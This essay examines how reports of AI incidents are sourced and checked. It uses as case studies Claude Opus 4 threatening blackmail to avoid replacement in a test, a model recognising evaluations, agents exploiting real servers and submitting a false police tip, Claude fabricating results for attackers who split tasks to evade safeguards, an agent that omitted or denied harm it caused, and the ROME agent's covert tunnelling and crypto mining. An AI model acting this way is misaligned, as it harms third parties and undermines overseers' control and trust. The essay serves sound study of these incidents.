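Even careful writers shorten the chain of sources. One US Air Force officer made the claim in a talk, two editors at a British society wrote it down, and the Air Force itself first commented on it to deny it. Full Fact nevertheless describes the Air Force as the original source.

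But the central error in this case, the claim that somebody had run a test, was already in the society's summary, and the PC Gamer headline kept both "simulation" and "simulated". Going back to an earlier document only protects against errors introduced after it, so an editor who had opened the summary on 1 June and copied it exactly would still have recorded an event that never happened.

### How often records survive a check

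The best measurement of how well incident records match their sources comes from a November 2026 preprint, *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, by Wang, Alam and colleagues. The preprint describes ROGUE-AI, a system that first checks whether reports of agent incidents are correct, then rebuilds the incidents offline to test their causes.

Software agents ran six rounds of web searches and collected records of 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent then compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's postmortem, a vendor's confirmation, a security advisory, a researcher's own disclosure or a victim's account.

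| Result of the check | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stood as recorded | 168 | 66% |
| Stood after a correction | 76 | 30% |
| Conflicted with its sources | 2 | 1% |
| Remained unconfirmed | 7 | 3% |

A third of the records were therefore not entirely accurate as first written. The corrections usually changed a number, a date or the name of a model, and rarely showed that the event had not happened. Even if all seven unconfirmed records turned out to be false, only nine of the 253 (under 4%) would be completely wrong.

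How much an error in press coverage matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to know whether coding agents ever delete live databases can tolerate a wrong date, but a wrong model name would distort a count of incidents per model. The model's name is one of the details that often needed correcting.

The 30% is not an error rate for the press, because the records were summaries compiled by software, and a wrong number might have come from the searching agent rather than a journalist. Many of the incidents are also attacks that researchers demonstrated and wrote up, and a record based on such a write-up has fewer chances to pick up errors than one based on a news story. Wang and colleagues give only one total for all corrections, so it is unclear whether records based on news stories needed more of them.

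The verifier ran on two Claude language models, and a person stepped in only when no agent could confirm a source. For other stages, Wang and colleagues tested the software's judgement directly. For example, one of them reread 30 incidents and agreed with every label for cause and attacker. For verification, they report the corrections, which show how many errors the models found but not how many they missed or introduced.

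A record can match its source and still be wrong, because the source may be wrong. If a company misidentifies the cause of an incident in its postmortem and the record repeats the mistake, checking the record against the postmortem won't catch it.

One of the two conflicting records concerns the Swedish television season. Wang and colleagues use it as their example of a headline that blames an agent for a human mistake, although the claim is better described as disputed. They cite only a trade-press article from Tom's Hardware for it.

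The study also shows how often an editor has no source closer to the incident than press coverage. After the check, 199 incidents were eligible for rebuilding, and 29 of these (15%) rested on news alone. The share is probably higher among the 72 incidents that involve realized harm, because the other 127 are of kinds that normally begin with a document by the people who did the work: 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated, 28 come from developers' own evaluations and 10 come from threat reports. If all 29 news-only incidents involved realized harm, they would make up 40% of the 72. The true figure is somewhere below that, but it is likely to be well above 15%.

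### One origin and its copies

In the drone story, small details show where the coverage came from. Robinson and Bridgewater reported that the conference had just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates. Defence Connect and Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim* repeated both numbers. Attendance is irrelevant to a story about a rogue drone, so the repetition suggests that the writers worked from the same text. An editor can use irrelevant details like these, along with shared mistakes and odd phrases, to tell copies from independent reports.

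Two cases don't prove that most coverage has a single origin, and coverage of some incidents clearly has several. For the break-in at Hugging Face, both companies published accounts and an independent investigator read the agents' messages. An editor therefore has to trace the articles about each incident back to their sources.

The OECD's monitor, AIM, doesn't trace its sources in this way, and its method lets copies influence a record directly. If its language model sorts the articles about one event into different categories, AIM gives the event the most common one, so nine rewrites of a false story would outweigh one correction. AIM chooses the three articles behind each summary by their outlets' standing in their own countries. It may therefore pass over a local paper that interviewed the witness in favor of a national paper that copied it. The software writes the summary when it adds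 the event, so a correction published the following week wouldn't normally change it.

### How one event becomes several

AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that a later article about the same event is "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

In a hypothetical case, a man dies after months of conversation with a chatbot. Newspapers report the death on 1 March, and their articles over the next four days join one entry. In June his family sues the developer, and the new articles form a new cluster.

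AIM has a second check that could still connect the two. It converts the summary of the new cluster into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It then looks for the ten existing entries whose embeddings are most similar, using a measure called cosine similarity:

*similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)*

Here A and B are the two lists of numbers, A · B is the sum of the products of their matching items, and |A| and |B| are their lengths as vectors. Texts with very similar meanings score close to 1. A language model checks whether any of the ten closest summaries describes the same event.

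The March summary is about a death and the June summary is about a lawsuit. If other families have sued chatbot companies, their cases may be closer to the June summary and fill all ten places. The language model would then not be given the March entry, and AIM would list a second incident. A court ruling the next year could lead AIM to list a third.

Mengesha and colleagues saw this effect when they used AIM to look for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm. A language model found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. For 2024, they went from eight matches to one case. These figures don't isolate the effect of the four-day window, because articles about general patterns also inflated the totals. But deaths that lead to lawsuits stay in the news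 for months or years. An analyst who counted the 77 matches as separate cases would have overstated the number by a factor of about 25.

Mengesha and colleagues still consider a database that overcounts in this way a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm never reaches the news. That may be true of the total for a broad category, but it doesn't help establish whether two entries describe the same death.

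Primary sources make it easier to match reports of the same incident because they usually include an identifier. Two articles that cite the same court case number concern the same lawsuit, and the complaint will give the date of the death. An editor who has read the complaint can attach both articles to one record, even if their headlines differ. The OECD plans to add court rulings and supervisory authorities' decisions to AIM, which should make this matching easier.

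### How anyone knows

The society's summary was wrong about the test, but readers could see from it how weak the evidence was. The whole story was based on a few lines about one talk in a long review of two days of talks. The passage that Willison copied gives no date, place or programme for the test. Someone who had read it could have asked who ran the simulation and when, and after a single enquiry the society replied that nobody had run it.

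News articles often leave out where a claim came from because it makes a story less exciting. "The Air Force tested" implies stronger evidence than "a colonel told a conference" and gives readers no reason to ask further questions.

The summary was a primary source for what the society reported about Hamilton's talk, but a secondary source for the simulation. Hamilton had taken the scenario from outside the military, and Full Fact found no details of who devised it. The story passed from an unidentified author to Hamilton, then to the two editors, the press and social media, so the oldest web page was at least two steps from the scenario's author.

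A source should explain the basis for its claims in enough detail for a reader to judge them. Primary sources do this more often than reports that repeat them, which is enough reason to look for them first. There are exceptions, however. A good news article may explain that its reporter read an internal memo and spoke to two engineers who were on duty, while a company may state the cause of an outage in one sentence and publish nothing to support it.

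### AIID's order of preference

AIID turns this into a procedure for choosing a baseline report, the source an editor uses to establish a new record. The baseline report needn't be the first article to appear. Atherton and McGregor set out four levels of preference and name something to avoid at each.

| Order | Preferred source | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing, regulator's notice, recall report or company disclosure | A document that is inaccessible, fragmentary or impossible for ordinary readers to interpret without press coverage |
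| 2 | An independent report with clear sourcing, enough detail and a stable public address | A paywalled article when an equally strong free one exists |
| 3 | A specialist or local source with facts that appear nowhere else | Rewrites that add no reporting and obscure the original |
| 4 | A firsthand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it | Screenshots and reposts with no traceable origin |

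Journalism appears second and third in this list, and an editor may choose it over a primary document that readers cannot open or understand. Atherton and McGregor value journalism for two reasons. First, a baseline has to be usable by the public, who should be able to check a record without a subscription or a law degree. Second, an institution can be an authority on what it said and did but still protect itself when the question is who was responsible. A journalist is more independent, though perhaps working with partial access or anonymous sources. They think the strongest record often combines institutional and journalistic sources.

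Wang and colleagues use a different order when they choose which incidents to rebuild. They put a company's own postmortem first, followed by a vendor's confirmation, a security advisory, a researcher's disclosure, a victim's account and, last, news alone. AIID ranks a victim's social media post below an independent news report, while ROGUE-AI ranks it above one. The difference fits their purposes, because rebuilding an incident requires technical details that a victim may have on screen, while an editor writing for the public needs an account that somebody else has checked.

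Ranking the customer's account above the vendor's, or the reverse, works better for individual claims than for a whole incident, because the customer may know best what was lost and the vendor may know best what the agent did. A record can cite both without deciding which is the better source overall.

AIID also prefers the earliest free report when several are equally good. This keeps its sources close in time to the event and saves editors from choosing among near-identical articles, but it can also favour a version written before anyone has checked the story. The earliest free source on the drone was the society's uncorrected summary, and waiting a day would have produced a much better record. Atherton and McGregor partly deal with this by telling editors to add later authoritative documents to the record.

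### Sources that protect themselves

A fair objection is that primary sources often come from the party with the most to hide. A developer explaining why its agent deleted a customer's files is also writing for investors, regulators and the customer's lawyers. On this view, requiring editors to prefer primary sources lets the accused company write the record of its own incident.

The drone story is a mild example. Two statements from the Air Force agree that no test took place but differ on who was at fault. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" in his talk, while Stefanek said that Hamilton's remarks were probably "taken out of context", which puts at least part of the blame on the people who reported them. A recording of the talk would show which is right.

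Being close to an event doesn't guarantee an honest or accurate account, even when no lawyer is involved. In tests that Wang and colleagues ran, one model acting as an agent was the closest source on the harm it caused, yet in more than half of the harmful sessions its final message omitted or denied that harm.

Press coverage often carries the same bias as a company's own statement, but the bias is harder to see. An article that repeats a company's explanation is no more independent than the company. In the original statement, a reader can see who is speaking, which questions are avoided and which words the lawyers seem to have chosen. A reporter may paraphrase "we found no evidence of customer impact" as "no customers were affected", which is a stronger claim than the company made.

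An editor should use a company's statement as evidence of what it admits, and look for a second source on anything it has a reason to deny. Hamilton's correction is fairly strong evidence because it embarrassed him and he was the only known source of the story. Stefanek's denial adds less, since a spokesperson would probably have issued it whether or not the story was true.

### Documents that are closed, unreadable or altered

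Many primary sources are closed to the public. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a duty to combine those reports or share them publicly. They note that the state laws in California and, from 2027, New York do not require public disclosure either. The best account of an incident may therefore be in a regulator's files while the public has only a newspaper story. Other primary sources are public but too technical or fragmentary for most readers.

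The preference for primary sources applies only where an editor can open the original. A record can rest on press coverage when nothing better is available, as long as it is labelled that way and someone checks again when a court case or an official report appears. For a technical document, an editor can cite the original for the facts and attach a clear news article to explain them. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors not to rely on search result snippets, which may leave out a sentence that changes the meaning.

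Open documents can also change. The society updated its conference page on 2 June, so someone who opened it a week later would have found the correction alongside the story. Anyone who wanted to know what the press had read the day before the update would have needed a copy such as Willison's, a secondary source that preserved part of the original text.

AIID stores the complete text of each report, because a link alone proves only that a page once existed at that address. Editors may remove menus and advertisements, but they must not paraphrase or improve the wording. When a page is hard to convert, they should keep the original file so that a colleague can check the converted text against it.

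### When a newspaper is the nearest source

Some newspaper stories report information that hasn't been published anywhere else. For example, an employee might show a reporter an internal memo about an agent that sent confidential files to the wrong client, and the company might refuse to comment. The memo is the primary source, but the public can't read it, so the reporter's article is the nearest available source. An editor who waits for the company to publish its own account may never see one. Companies have later confirmed some newspaper accounts of this kind.

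Such an article deserves to rank above a rewrite, although both are press coverage. An editor can tell them apart by asking whether the reporter saw or heard something that had not already been published. Aftonbladet's story about the Swedish television season meets this test, even though its sources are unnamed, while the foreign articles that only repeated it do not. Motherboard's coverage of the drone story also meets it, because its reporter asked the society a question and got an answer that was not in the summary.

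An editor should ask how much of an article the reporter witnessed and how much came from others. If the reporter read a memo about an accident, the article is good evidence of what the memo says. It is weaker evidence that the memo is right, particularly if its author was guessing at the cause the morning after the accident. The editor can name the memo as the basis of the claim, attribute the description of it to the newspaper, and leave the cause as alleged until someone publishes a log.

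## What developer disclosures can establish

The company that built or ran an AI system usually has the logs that could settle what caused an incident. If it publishes an account, that may be the closest one outsiders ever get, but the company also has the most at stake in how the incident is described. What the account can establish depends on whether it covers the developer's own tests, an accident its system caused, or someone else's misuse of the system.

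### System cards, incident reports and threat reports

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Any bad behaviour described in the card happened in a setting the developer built. An incident report covers something the system did to a real party. In a threat report, the developer describes how hackers, fraudsters or others misused its system and how the developer responded.

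| Document | What only the developer knows | What it gains or loses by publishing | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The full prompts, the exact model version and every run, including those it left out | It looks candid and its model looks powerful, but customers may take fright | The behaviour, if they have the model and the prompts |
| Incident report | The system's instructions and actions, and when staff noticed | It risks lawsuits and regulation, but it tells the story first and chooses the words | Traces on the affected party's systems, if someone names that party |
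| Threat report | The attackers' accounts, their prompts and the model's replies | It admits that its safeguards failed, but shows that it caught the attackers | Traces in the victims' networks, if the developer publishes technical indicators |

Technical indicators are details such as internet addresses and file fingerprints. Other organisations can search their own logs for these details to find out whether the same attackers visited their systems.

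A developer that discloses nothing avoids the losses disclosure can bring but also misses the gains. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* praises Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for reporting alarming test results, and supposes that most of its competitors would rather keep such results quiet. If so, the number of disclosures per company measures openness at least as much as danger. Anthropic publishes all three kinds of document, and the main cases below are its own.

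### The blackmail result

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages. Its best-known passage, which Willison quotes, describes a test in which Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also told the model, in its standing instructions, to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

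The scenario left the model two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting being replaced. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values, and it did so more often when they implied that the new system's values were different. In versions that allowed a wider range of actions, Anthropic found that the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

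The 84% is therefore a conditional probability, and it covers only one of the two factors that determine how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use:

*P(blackmail) = P(such a situation arises) × P(blackmail, given the situation)*

Suppose one session in ten million gave a model similar emails, similar instructions and no other way to avoid replacement. If the test rate carried over exactly, blackmail would occur in about one session in twelve million. The figure of one in ten million is invented, because nobody has measured how often such situations arise, and nobody knows whether the test rate would carry over.

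News headlines gave quite different impressions of this result. Axios came closest with *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), claiming only an ability. Fortune's headline, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025), suggests a real engineer with a real affair. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reads like a report of a completed crime, and Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* presents Anthropic's own staff as the targets.

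All four articles explain lower down that this was a test, so the headlines mainly mislead people who read nothing else. But the body of an article can leave out details too. Ynetnews says the testers prompted the model to consider its available courses of action, whereas the instruction in the card was about consequences for the model's *goals*, which arguably pushed it towards protecting itself. Readers need the original wording to judge how much the test encouraged the result.

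The card is good evidence that the model behaved this way in this scenario. Anthropic ran the test and had little reason to invent a result that made its new product look dangerous. O'Reilly reports that other researchers reproduced the behaviour in Claude and in other models. Anthropic's follow-up tested 16 models, as Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment*, and Anthropic emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own models. That finding is useful to researchers, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, since customers are less likely to leave over a flaw that competitors share.

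Later results are harder to interpret. Anthropic chose not to report full results for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on the blackmail scenario and two similar ones. In the passage of the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* that Willison reproduces, Anthropic explains that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Because all the runs were variants of three core scenarios, Anthropic suspected that the model recognised the test even when it didn't say so. Anthropic's alignment researchers have since written that the company made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But a lower blackmail rate alone can't show whether newer models are less inclined to blackmail people or better at spotting a well-known test.

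AIID's editors would treat the blackmail result as a hazard, not an incident. The engineer, the affair and the company were all fictional, so nobody suffered harm or came close to it. Atherton and McGregor similarly say that a deceptive image generated in a laboratory demonstration is usually only a hazard until somebody circulates it to mislead or defraud people. If a deployed assistant sent the same threat to a real employee, that would probably qualify as an incident, even if the company replaced the assistant anyway.

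### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, describes how hackers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack other organisations. The company says it detected the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. According to the report, the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic "validated a handful of successful intrusions". In the ten days after detecting the operation, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities.

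The attackers had built software that split each attack into small tasks, which looked legitimate individually, and passed them to several copies of Claude. They also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing their clients' defences. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did most of the work in between. The steps people approved included moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take.

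Anthropic's best-known claim is that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. The company says it based the figure on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it doesn't publish the calculation or define the unit of work. It applies the percentage to "tactical operations" in one place, and in another it puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort".

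The unit makes a large difference. Anthropic gives two worked examples with approximate times. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. The human share of the time is:

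*human share = human minutes ÷ (human minutes + Claude's minutes)*

The human share of the time in these two examples is at most 10 ÷ (10 + 60), or about 14%, and at least 2 ÷ (2 + 240), or about 1%. Claude therefore did between 86 and 99% of the work measured by time, which is mostly above the published range. Its share of the decisions to escalate would be close to zero, because a person had to approve each one. Neither measure includes the labour of building the attack software, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its own figure does.

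The next day in the press, SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) changed the unit again, reporting that the attackers had automated 80 to 90% of "the intrusion lifecycle". People controlled the passage from one stage to the next, but a reader could easily take this figure to mean that nearly every stage ran without them.

Anthropic also argues that the speed of the operation "proves the use of an autonomous model". At its peak the group made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. No human could type that fast, so the rate rules out a person chatting with Claude and copying its advice. But the attackers' software kept track of each attack and managed its phases, and an ordinary program can send requests at that speed. The speed is strong evidence that the operation was automated, but it is weak evidence of how much the model decided, because the rate would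 be high whether Claude was choosing the next move or filling in the steps of a fixed plan.

The report contains a diagram, a description of six phases and the two worked examples. Anthropic names no victims, reproduces no prompts or logs and provides no technical indicators. It also gives no reasons for attributing the campaign to China, although SecureWorld quotes it as having "high confidence" in the attribution. Some of these omissions are defensible, because victims may not want publicity, authorities may still be investigating, and a full set of prompts would help imitators. Anthropic also shared information privately with authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations. They may know much more, but readers without that information cannot confirm the campaign from the report.

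GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group") is one of Anthropic's internal labels for people it has observed abusing AI, as the company explained in a threat report of September 2026. A security firm therefore can't look the group up in its own files unless somebody tells it which addresses or tools the group used. A victim's statement, a government's attribution or another firm's matching logs could each confirm part of the account.

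Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude and what Claude replied, but it said it had no visibility beyond the use of Claude. It still wrote that the case probably reflects how other companies' leading models behave, which it could not establish from its logs.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings in its replies and occasionally made up data, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic describes this as a problem for the attackers, who had to check every result. It is also a problem for investigators, because a transcript in which Claude reports a successful break-in doesn't establish that one took place. Anthropic says it validated the intrusions it counted but doesn't explain how. It also used Claude extensively to analyse the investigation's data, so readers would benefit from knowing which conclusions a person checked.

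Anthropic's interests in this report are mixed. Admitting that hackers had talked Claude into an espionage campaign was embarrassing. But near the end, Anthropic argues that the abilities behind the attack make Claude crucial for defence, and it advises security teams to experiment with AI. The admission that Claude invented results is more credible than the claim that it did 80 to 90% of the work, because only the latter supports that argument.

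The share of work done by AI is a poor measure of how much it contributed to the harm, because an experienced group might have broken into the same organisations with more staff and more time. In its 2026 report, Anthropic tries to measure "uplift", meaning how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. Uplift is a more useful measure, but it has to be estimated because logs don't record what would have happened without AI.

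### The false murder tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes Claude models interfering with other organisations' websites and systems during Anthropic's own work. The publication followed a review that began in July. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, the review started with security tests that were supposed to run offline and later covered tests on live websites, training environments and staff use.

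Anthropic sorts the behaviour into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits in Claude's own web tool. ITmedia describes an example of the first category, in which a university's online analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in the site and ran its calculation on the university's server. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes another case, in which a practice version of a government form either failed to open or closed by accident, so an unreleased model went to the real agency's site and submitted the real form. This happened several times in the same evaluation.

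Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", its term for a model working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The case that attracted the most attention fits that description less well. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then performing them. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Claude filled in the form as if it were a witness, wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and submitted it with the name and contact fields empty.

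Whether Claude acted without instruction depends on the details of the prompt, which only Anthropic had. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the relevant sentence from the company's report. Anthropic had told Claude to perform tasks on the page and barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". It is therefore inaccurate to say that Claude went rogue. It is also inaccurate to say that it followed orders, because nobody had asked it to lie to the police, and one could argue that a false witness statement is a destructive submission.

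There is evidence of the event itself from outside the company. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records and confirmed that it had gone to spam without reaching detectives, as Anderson reports in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*. Neither party could have established this alone, because the police had no reason to connect an anonymous tip with an AI company, and Anthropic could not see what happened to the tip after Claude sent it. The police released a statement before Anthropic's report appeared, in the interests of "transparency and accountability", according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

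The event might qualify as near harm under AIID's rules. It began in a test but went beyond it, because the form was real. The police website's spam filter, which was independent of Claude, stopped the tip. An editor would still have to decide whether a vague, anonymous tip could readily have caused harm, perhaps by wasting detectives' time or casting suspicion on an innocent person.

### What the press changed

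Several outlets left out the ambiguity about Claude's instructions. NDTV Profit called Claude "rogue" in its headline, *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, though the syndicated article below it doesn't use the word. Business Today's *Anthropic restricts Claude web access after model submits fake police tip* describes the tip as a case of agents that "bypassed digital safeguards", although anyone could fill in the form. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* calls Claude a "rogue AI" but mentions in the same sentence that its instructions had not explicitly barred it from submitting forms.

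Some reports also left out the outcome. Observator News mentions the fabricated information in an article about the Swedish television season but doesn't mention that the tip went to spam, so a reader might suppose that detectives had followed a false lead. The local station FOX 29 gives the outcome in its headline, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*.

In another change, The Insider merged two sources. NDTV Profit, citing a State Department spokesman, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. The spokesman added that all were incomplete and that the department had not processed them. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* gives the figure in a separate paragraph from the findings of Anthropic's report. A later Insider article lists the applications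 among the report's contents and calls them "false" as well as incomplete. Anthropic had not named the agencies involved. The applications may be the real government forms mentioned in its report, but the report is not the source of the number 20.

The reports also differ on small facts. ITmedia says Anthropic notified the police on 8 October, while the police give the date as 7 October. FOX 29 reports that Anthropic and the police met on the 8th, which may explain the discrepancy. ITmedia writes that Anthropic will cut internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its safeguards work, whereas NDTV Profit mentions restrictions on "some types of internet access".

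Official statements can also repeat a developer's account. The White House described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, which is much harsher than Anthropic's "minimal real-world impact". But it attributed the assurance that the activity had stopped to the company. On that point the government was a secondary source, and its statement adds no further evidence. The word "fraudulent" also implies an intention to deceive, but Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and that the company's view may change.

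### A rule for admissions

For most of this evidence, a developer's admission against its own interest confirms that the event happened, but its account of the cause, scale and remedy remains a claim. Companies seldom admit to accidents that didn't happen, but they have good reason to choose a flattering explanation for the ones they admit. The police records in Philadelphia support the first part of this rule. The second part can be tested on what Anthropic has published since July 2026 about a more serious set of incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests.

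Anthropic's account of the cause changed within six weeks. On 30 July it said it had mistakenly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner. Claude therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. On 9 September Anthropic reported two problems in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A record that gave the misunderstanding as the established cause would have needed revising in September, even though the July explanation wasn't false.

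The number of reported incidents also rose. In July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and reported three incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that in September the company disclosed a fourth, which its scan of the transcripts had missed. The original search had therefore found at most three-quarters of the incidents. The October report allows for missed incidents by limiting its claim of minimal impact to cases "identified to date" in four categories.

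A narrow statement can also mislead without being wrong. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that a review of recent internal evaluations had found no cases of a model breaking through Anthropic's sandbox, or isolated test environment, to reach unauthorised outside resources. In October the company disclosed that models had misused outside websites in its evaluations. Both statements can be true, because a model that already has internet access can misuse a website without breaking out of the sandbox. But anyone who took the earlier statement to mean that no outside systems were affected would have been badly misinformed.

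Remedies are the hardest part of a disclosure to check. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described new monitoring in the company's training environments, wider monitoring of how staff use the models, and a pause on some environments until someone could review them. According to the police, the automated process behind the murder tip ran until the company found the tip on 28 September. The August measures may have worked as described in the places they covered, but they evidently didn't stop that process. Axios relays Anthropic's claim that the safeguards on Claude's public versions would have blocked the July break-ins. Anthropic may well be right, but showing it would take a rerun with the safeguards on. Outside audits would help with such claims. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the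 Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand one of its risk reports but has not done so.

A developer's account of what caused an incident can itself be an admission. The September explanation, which said the company's own model was reckless, deserves more weight than the July one, which spread the responsibility by blaming a misunderstanding with a partner. This is true even before considering what outside investigators found. An editor should ask whether each sentence goes against the company's interests, rather than treating every statement about the event as confirmed and every statement about its cause as doubtful.

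In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic's admission that hackers used Claude against other organisations can count as confirmed, because the company held the accounts and the prompts and had to concede that its safeguards had failed. Its statement that Claude fabricated results can also count as confirmed. The attribution to China stays alleged because it is an accusation against someone else, not an admission. The claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work also stays alleged, as does the number of successful intrusions until a victim comes forward or Anthropic explains how it validated them.

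## What preprints and peer-reviewed papers can establish

Developers and outside researchers also report incidents in research papers. Many of these first appear as preprints, which authors post online before peer review or without it. When a paper claims that a particular event took place, peer review adds little to the evidence, though readers often trust preprints less because they lack it. It matters more whether the authors have released their logs, code or data.

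### What peer review checks

In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few experts in the field, who ask whether the method suits the question, whether the conclusions follow from the results and whether the work is new. They may demand another experiment or a missing comparison. But they normally work from the manuscript and whatever the authors attach to it. They don't interview the engineer who was on duty or search the company's servers, so if the authors report that an agent attacked a network, the reviewers generally accept this without verifying it.

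Peer review works better for general findings than for accounts of a single event. An expert can often see from the manuscript that an experiment was badly designed, and other laboratories can repeat the experiment. An event happens once, and a mistaken account of it can read as convincingly as a correct one.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that reviewers accept 60% of papers with a sound method and 20% of those with a flawed one. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that the method is sound from 50% to 75%. Suppose the same reviewers accept 60% of papers that describe an event correctly and 55% of those whose authors misread their logs. The ratio is then about 1.1, and acceptance raises the probability that the account is correct only from 50% to 52%.

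Released logs can be much stronger evidence than a written description, because outsiders can search them for explanations the authors missed. They aren't proof, since authors choose what to release and could alter it. But a log of thousands of timestamped commands is much harder to fake consistently than a paragraph of description.

### Three kinds of paper

How much review helps also depends on what the authors did.

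| What the authors did | What the paper can establish | What it leaves open | What peer review adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed an event | What they saw, and what they think caused it | Whether they identified the cause correctly | Little, unless reviewers see the logs |
| Demonstrated a weakness | That an attack works on the version they tested | Whether anyone has used it to cause harm | A check on the design of the test |
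| Counted events that others reported | What the collected reports contain, under the paper's definitions | Whether the reports are true, and how common such events are | A check on the definitions, arithmetic and inferences |

One paper can do more than one of these things, so an editor should ask which one supports the claim in the record.

### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

*Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents ROME, a coding agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Most of this long technical report covers training methods and test scores. It describes an incident in a section on training data but doesn't mention it in the abstract, so an editor searching abstracts for incidents would have missed it. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the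 team first published the report in December 2025 and revised it in January. The main news coverage came in March 2026.

The team was using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic "consistent with cryptomining-related activity". The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with sessions in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to it.

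The team reports that in one case the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address, which is a connection made from inside a protected network that lets an outside computer send commands back in. The team also reports seeing computing capacity diverted from training to mine cryptocurrency. It says that these events "were not triggered by prompts requesting tunneling or mining" and that the tasks did not require them.

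The account contains no raw logs, dates or amounts of money, and it doesn't identify the owner of the outside address. The report lists nearly 90 names without indicating who examined the records. The account also refers only to "the agent", not to ROME by name. Elsewhere, the team says it used other models, including Claude, to generate training examples for ROME. References to reinforcement learning suggest that the agent was an early version of ROME, but the account appears in the section on preparing data, so another model can't be ruled out.

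The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The March coverage contains no confirmation from anyone outside the team. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised the alarm, so Alibaba Cloud could provide some confirmation, but it belongs to the same corporate group.

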